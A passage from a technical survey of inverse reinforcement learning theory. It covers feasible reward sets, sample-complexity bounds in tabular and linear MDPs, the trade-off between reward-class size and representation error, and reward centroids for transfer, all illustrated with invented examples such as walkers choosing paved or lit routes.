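The penalties do not count towards this size because the estimated reward keeps them unchanged. A set with a single V and every possible table of penalties contains infinitely many rewards, but if the expert policy is known, estimating the set takes no more draws than estimating one reward.

This makes the size of Θ hard to compare with the size of a reward class. A designer usually chooses features or rewards, and the unknown dynamics determine which value function corresponds to each reward. In a linear MDP, though, a d-dimensional reward class produces a small class of value functions. In a tabular problem, nearby rewards have nearby optimal value functions, so a cover of the reward class also gives a cover of those functions.

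For each pair in Θ, Zhao and colleagues compare the true reward with the estimated reward built from the same pair. This comparison is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance, which compares each reward with the nearest one in the other set. They also prove that planning with an estimated reward loses little performance if the estimate is accurate for a near-optimal policy and does not exceed the true reward in any entry. Their algorithms meet the second condition by estimating rewards pessimistically.

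The guarantee does not identify the expert's pair in Θ. Lazzati and colleagues point out that, even when the dynamics and the expert's policy are known exactly, no algorithm can always return one reward under which every policy earns nearly what it earns under the true reward. A learner with accurate estimates for all of Θ still needs other information to choose among them.

### What remains open for linear MDPs

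In linear MDPs, CATY-IRL's bounds on demonstrations and episodes depend on d, not on S. The bound on episodes comes from the exploration method discussed above, so it omits the same large term in 1/ε. It is also the same for one reward as for all linear rewards, whereas in tabular problems the two bounds differ by a factor of about S.

In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues had no lower bound for scoring rewards in linear MDPs. In their 2025 version, they only conjecture that the factor d² is unavoidable. They base this on a known lower bound for finding a near-optimal policy under one given reward. That bound does not prove the conjecture, because CATY-IRL only has to estimate the best return, and a learner might be able to do this without finding a policy that achieves it.

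The 2025 version also covers learners that cannot explore and have only a fixed set of episodes from a behavioural policy. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no amount of such data is enough to estimate every reward's score if the behavioural policy never takes some actions. In the earlier example of a hall with an unopened door, the candidate reward scores 0.5 if the door leads to the attic and 0 if it leads to the cellar.

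Their offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, therefore estimates the lowest and highest scores that are consistent with the data. In tabular problems, it needs a number of behavioural episodes of order

H⁴ log(1/δ) · (S + log(1/δ))/(ε² ρ_b),

where ρ_b is again the behavioural policy's smallest visit probability. Lazzati and colleagues leave the offline problem open for linear MDPs, because this way of measuring what the data cover does not carry over to them.

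## What happens when the reward class is made larger or smaller?

Enlarging a reward class lowers the representation error or leaves it unchanged, because every reward in the old class is still available. The estimation error tends to rise, because the learner must evaluate more candidate rewards accurately from the same demonstrations. The set of rewards that explain the expert also grows or stays the same, because any reward that explained the expert before still does. More data reduces the estimation error, but even unlimited demonstrations cannot rule out any reward in the class that is consistent with the expert's exact policy.

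Suppose a designer describes meals only by their sweetness, which is 1 for the muffin, 0.8 for the cake and 0 for the soup, and the reward is a weight θ times the sweetness. If the expert eats the muffin, θ must be at least 0, so every reward that explains this choice ranks the cake above the soup, except the zero reward. If each meal can have its own reward instead, the cake may be better or worse than the soup. In both cases, watching the expert eat more muffins doesn't narrow the set of rewards that explain the choice.

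### The best number of features

Syed and Schapire's theorem accounts for both estimation error and representation error. Suppose the planner is exact and the demonstrations are long enough that cutting them off makes no difference. As a share of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return, the learner then falls short of the expert by at most

3√(2 ln(2k/δ)/m) + 2ε_R,

where ε_R is the representation error. The square root is their log k bound solved for the error. The representation error counts twice because replacing the true reward with the closest one in the class can change the expert's return by ε_R per step and the learner's by the same amount in the other direction. More demonstrations reduce only the square root.

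In an invented example, k features leave a representation error of 1/k, with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The table gives the guaranteed loss under this formula and under the 2004 bound, which has √(2k ln(2k/δ)/m) in place of the sampling term.

| Features k | Loss from representation error | Total with the log k bound | Total with the k log k bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.304 | 0.309 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.210 | 0.264 |
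| 100 | 0.020 | 0.142 | 0.427 |
| 300 | 0.007 | 0.137 | 0.757 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.140 | 1.458 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.153 | 5.079 |

The best number of features, k, is near 300 under the log k bound and near 20 under the older bound. With 10 features, the guaranteed loss would be 0.2 even with unlimited demonstrations, which is worse than with 300 features and 10,000 demonstrations. Matching that 300-feature result with 20 features would take about 89,000 demonstrations.

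Under the log k bound, using too many features raises the guaranteed loss much less than using too few. Going from 300 features to 10,000 raises it by 12%, while cutting them to 20 raises it by more than half. Under the older bound, using 300 features instead of 20 nearly triples the guaranteed loss. The best k also grows faster with the data under the log k bound. When the number of demonstrations rises from 10,000 to a million, the best k rises from 288 to about 3,200, compared with a rise from 21 to about 92 under the older bound.

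These values of k minimise an upper bound on the loss and may not minimise the loss itself. No known lower bound grows with k when the weights are bounded, so extra features may require even less additional data than the log k bound suggests. The 2004 gridworld experiment does not test the trade-off, because both of its feature sets could express the true reward exactly.

### When the weights grow with the class

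The table assumes that the absolute values of the weights still add up to at most 1 as the designer adds features. This assumption often fails when the new features are finer versions of the old ones. If a reward gives 0.1 in one block of a map, its weight on that block is 0.1. If the designer splits the block into four, the same reward needs a weight of 0.1 on each part, or 0.4 in total.

If the weights can add up to B, the sampling term is B times as large. With k blocks and weights of up to 1 each, B can reach k. Syed and Schapire's formula then gives its lowest upper bound on the loss, 0.88, at k = 4. This bound is almost useless because the largest possible loss is 1.

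Most of that increase comes from the method of proof. The learner can add up the errors in how often the expert visits each block, as in the earlier comparison of reward classes. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is then at most

(√k + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√m + 2ε_R.

With the same invented representation error, this is smallest at about 54 blocks, where it is 0.135. So with the same data and representation error, the best k can be 288 or 54, depending on how the features divide up the reward.

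### Restrictions that make the feasible set jump

A smaller class can be harder to learn if the goal is to estimate the whole feasible set. With arbitrary reward tables, the learner can compensate for a small error in the dynamics by adjusting individual table entries. Metelli and colleagues give counterexamples for three common restrictions that prevent this adjustment.

One way to restrict the reward class is to make rewards depend only on the state. Suppose the agent in the earlier workshop example acts once and then receives a reward for the room it reaches. The expert's action leads to the workshop with probability 0.501, compared with 0.5 for the other action, so the workshop's reward must be at least as high as the hallway's. If the learner estimates the first probability as 0.499, it concludes that the hallway's reward must be at least as high as the workshop's. A reward of 1 for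 the workshop and −1 for the hallway is in the true set, but the closest reward in the estimated set is 0 for both. The distance between the sets is therefore 1, the largest possible.

If the reward may also depend on the action, the learner can add 0.001 to the reward for the expert's action and subtract 0.001 from the reward for the alternative. This makes the expert optimal under the estimated dynamics, so the estimated set contains a reward within 0.001 of the true one.

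By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.5 million draws of the expert's action are enough to avoid this reversal with 95% confidence. If the probability were 0.50001, it would take about 15 billion. No fixed number of draws is enough for every problem, so the whole set of state-only rewards has no PAC guarantee without further assumptions. Komanduru and Honorio's margin assumption rules out near-ties like this one.

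Another restriction is that rewards stay the same at every step. In a simplified version of Metelli and colleagues' example, an agent starts in a room and has two steps. Action X earns 0.9997 in this room and keeps the agent there with probability 0.501. Action Y earns 1 and keeps it there with probability 0.5. If the agent leaves, it earns 0.5 at the second step. The expert takes X first because the higher chance of staying adds 0.0005 to its expected reward at the second step, more than the 0.0003 it gives up. The second step is the last, so it then takes Y, which earns more.

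Now suppose the learner estimates that X keeps the agent in the room with probability 0.499. From the second step, the learner knows that Y earns at least as much as X. The expert's first choice then makes sense only if leaving the room is at least as good as staying and taking Y. The closest such reward gives 0.75 for both, a distance of 0.25. If rewards could change between steps, the learner would only need to raise the reward for X slightly at the first step.

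The third restriction requires the expert's action to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. Suppose the workshop problem again has two steps, with rewards between −1 and 1 that may depend on the action. The largest possible margin is 2.002, of which 2 comes from the immediate rewards and 0.002 from the slightly better chance of reaching the workshop. If the learner estimates that chance as exactly 0.5, the largest margin falls to 2. A required margin of 2.001 then makes the estimated set empty, although the true set is not. Metelli and colleagues' written definition also permits exact ties, which would keep the zero reward in the set. The example depends on requiring nearly the largest possible margin; with a margin of 1, the estimated set would still contain many rewards.

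The failures come from particular restrictions, not from having few parameters. For example, the linear rewards of a linear MDP have few parameters but still allow the adjustment.

### When only the zero reward is left

A class can also be too small to contain any explaining reward except zero. This happened in the restaurant example, where a single exception to the diner's usual choice left only θ = 0.

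Lazzati and colleagues state a general condition for linear rewards: the feasible set contains only the zero reward if, at every step, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from the features of the actions it rejects. As written, the condition is too broad because it pools features from all the states the expert visits. Suppose that in one state the expert's action has feature 1/3 and the alternative has 0, and that in another state the expert's action has 1 and the alternative has 2/3. No threshold separates {1/3, 1} from {0, 2/3}, but any positive weight explains both choices.

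The conclusion does hold if one compares actions within each state by subtracting the features of each rejected action from those of the chosen one. If no non-zero weight vector has a non-negative inner product with all of these differences, only the zero reward is left. In linear MDPs, this test also works for multi-step problems, because the long-run value of an action is linear in the same features. Komanduru and Honorio's case where the vectors surround the origin has the same geometry.

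The more features a class has, the more states this test needs to expose it as unsuitable. Suppose a one-step problem has two actions per state and the expert's choices have nothing to do with the d features, so the feature differences between chosen and rejected actions point in independent random directions. A 1962 theorem by Wendel shows that some non-zero weight vector still explains every choice with probability 1 for up to d states and exactly one half for 2d states. With 64 features, this probability is 1 for 64 states, one half for 128 and less than 1 in 100,000 for 192.

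Explaining the expert's behavior in a few states is therefore a very weak test of a large class. The test is stronger for a small class, which fails if only the zero reward fits the behavior. That failure doesn't show whether the class is missing a feature or the expert made a mistake.

### The same behaviour, different predictions

Suppose a walker can take a paved road with street lights or a dark, unpaved track, and always takes the road. One designer's reward class uses a single feature, whether a route is paved. Another designer's class also includes whether the route is lit. Both classes contain rewards that explain the walker's choice, and a learner that uses any of these rewards will also take the road, unless the reward rates the two routes equally.

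In another town, one route is paved but dark and the other is lit but unpaved. The walker cares only about paving, so the true weights are (1, 0). The learner with one feature takes the paved route and loses nothing. The learner with two features can infer only that the two weights add up to at least 0. By symmetry, half of the weight pairs that satisfy this favour the lit route. If the learner picks one of these pairs at random, it has a 50% chance of taking the wrong route and losing the full reward of 1.

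More walks in the first town cannot separate the weights on paving and lighting, because the two always occur together there. If k features always occur together, demonstrations give some information about the sum of their weights but none about the other k − 1 directions in which the weights can vary. A single walk in the second town would show which of the two features the walker gives more weight.

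The learner with one feature predicted correctly only because its designer chose the right feature. If the walker cared about lighting instead, this learner would take the wrong route every time. The only reward left to it after observing the walker in both towns would be zero, because the first town requires a non-negative weight on paving and the second requires a non-positive one.

The same pattern holds for nested classes in general. For any policy in a new environment, the largest loss under a reward that explains the demonstrations can stay the same or rise as the class grows, because the maximum is over more rewards. A smaller class can give a better guarantee, but the guarantee applies only if the class contains the true reward.

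When the true reward is only close to the class, Syed and Schapire define representation error as the largest error over all states, including those the expert never visits. This definition is pessimistic in the original environment, where a badly represented state may hardly matter, but it is useful for transfer. In a new environment with the same states, the learner may visit that state often, but representation error still reduces its return by at most 2ε_R/(1 − γ), provided it has found the right weights.

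Demonstrations from several environments can reveal the missing directions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 theorem that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer, even if they do not fully identify the reward. It also notes that features inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration. The learner tries all the available dynamics in turn, then repeatedly picks the ones that should be most informative about the reward. How fast the error across these dynamics shrinks depends on the number of reward directions they can reveal together, not on the number of dynamics. In the walking example, the first town reveals one direction and the two towns together reveal both.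 For dynamics outside the available set, directions that no demonstration revealed add further error.

In experiments, this method needed substantially fewer demonstrations than one that did not choose the dynamics. The theory covers only linear rewards and a finite set of tabular environments, and it requires a longer initial round of demonstrations than the method seemed to need in practice.

### Averaging over the explaining rewards

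Demonstrations from a second environment are not always available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study a learner that has to act in a new environment with no information beyond the original demonstrations. It could plan with any reward that explains the demonstrations, at the risk of choosing a poor one. It could also minimise its worst-case loss over all such rewards, but this can be overly cautious and is generally hard to compute. They propose minimising the average loss over these rewards instead.

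A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is optimal for the average reward, called the centroid. In the walking example, the centroid gives paving and lighting equal weight. Suppose the second town also has a third route that is 60% paved and 60% lit. This route is better than the other two under the centroid, and a learner that takes it loses 0.4 whether the walker cares only about paving or only about lighting.

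The answer depends on which rewards are averaged. Lazzati and Metelli prove that limiting every entry of the reward table to between −1 and 1 can make some policies optimal for a larger share of rewards than others. They instead limit the value function V and the penalties in the formula for explaining rewards, choosing the limits so that every deterministic policy is optimal for the same share of rewards.

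With this choice, positive and negative values of V are equally common, so V averages to zero and drops out of the formula for the centroid. The penalty is zero for the expert's action and has the same average for every other action. After shifting and rescaling, the centroid for a deterministic expert is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all others in the states the expert visits. In other states, any action could be the best, so each gets 1/A.

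In visited states, the centroid is the free reward described earlier plus a constant. Averaging over every possible reward table therefore preserves almost no information beyond the policy. When the menu has no muffins, the centroid assigns the same reward to cake and soup. For a softmax expert, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability, which is also the reward that GenPQR's first step produces.

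### How many demonstrations the centroid takes

The centroid for a deterministic expert depends only on which states the expert visits and what it does there. Let p be the smallest probability that a demonstration visits any given state the expert can reach. As in the offline setting, one visit to each state is enough, so if the expert can reach S_E states,

m ≥ log(S_E/δ)/p

demonstrations recover the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. For S_E = 100, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 760. Lazzati and Metelli assume that each demonstration has at least S steps, so that it is long enough to reach every such state. The learner needs no environment samples from the original environment, but it has to know the dynamics of the new one to plan there.

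For a softmax expert, the learner also has to estimate action probabilities. Their bound on the number of demonstrations is then

m ≥ 16 log²(4SA/δ)/(p ε² π_min),

where ε is the largest permitted error in any entry of the centroid and π_min is a lower limit on the expert's action probabilities. If the expert can reach all 100 states, with four actions, ε = 0.1 and π_min = 0.05, this is about 340 million. The factors 1/ε² and 1/π_min account for most of the increase. In both bounds, the size of the reward table appears at most inside a logarithm, because the learner averages over what the demonstrations don't reveal instead of trying to learn it.

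In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the exact centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward. For a new environment, Lazzati and Metelli bound only the effect of errors in estimating the centroid. An error of ε changes the best achievable return by at most ε/(1 − γ). The true reward may still be far from the centroid, and more demonstrations do not reduce that distance.

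An example of the method uses a 10 by 10 grid with four arrow actions and one for staying put. The new environment reverses the arrows, so pressing "right" moves the agent left. In one test, the expert moves right for a few cells and then stops. The learner that plans with the centroid tries to repeat the expert's actions, much like a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure as closely as the new dynamics allow.

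A designer does not always want the learner to repeat the expert's actions. Suppose the expert presses "right" in three cells in a row and stays in the fourth. If the arrows are then reversed, the learner must press "left" three times to reach the fourth cell. It earns nothing on the way and 1 per step once there. It can instead pace repeatedly between two cells, earning 1 by pressing "right" in the first cell, which moves it one cell to the left, and 0.2 by returning. With a discount factor of 0.95, walking to the fourth cell is worth 17.1 and pacing is worth 12.2. With a discount factor of 0.7, walking there is worth 1.1 and pacing is worth 2.2, so the learner never reaches the fourth cell.

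A designer who knows that the expert cares about where it is, not which buttons it presses, can restrict the class to state-only rewards. Reversing the arrows then only changes the names of the actions. If the discount factor stays the same, the expert's path is optimal in the new environment under every reward in this smaller class that explains the expert's behavior. The same restriction made the feasible set change abruptly when the dynamics were slightly wrong.
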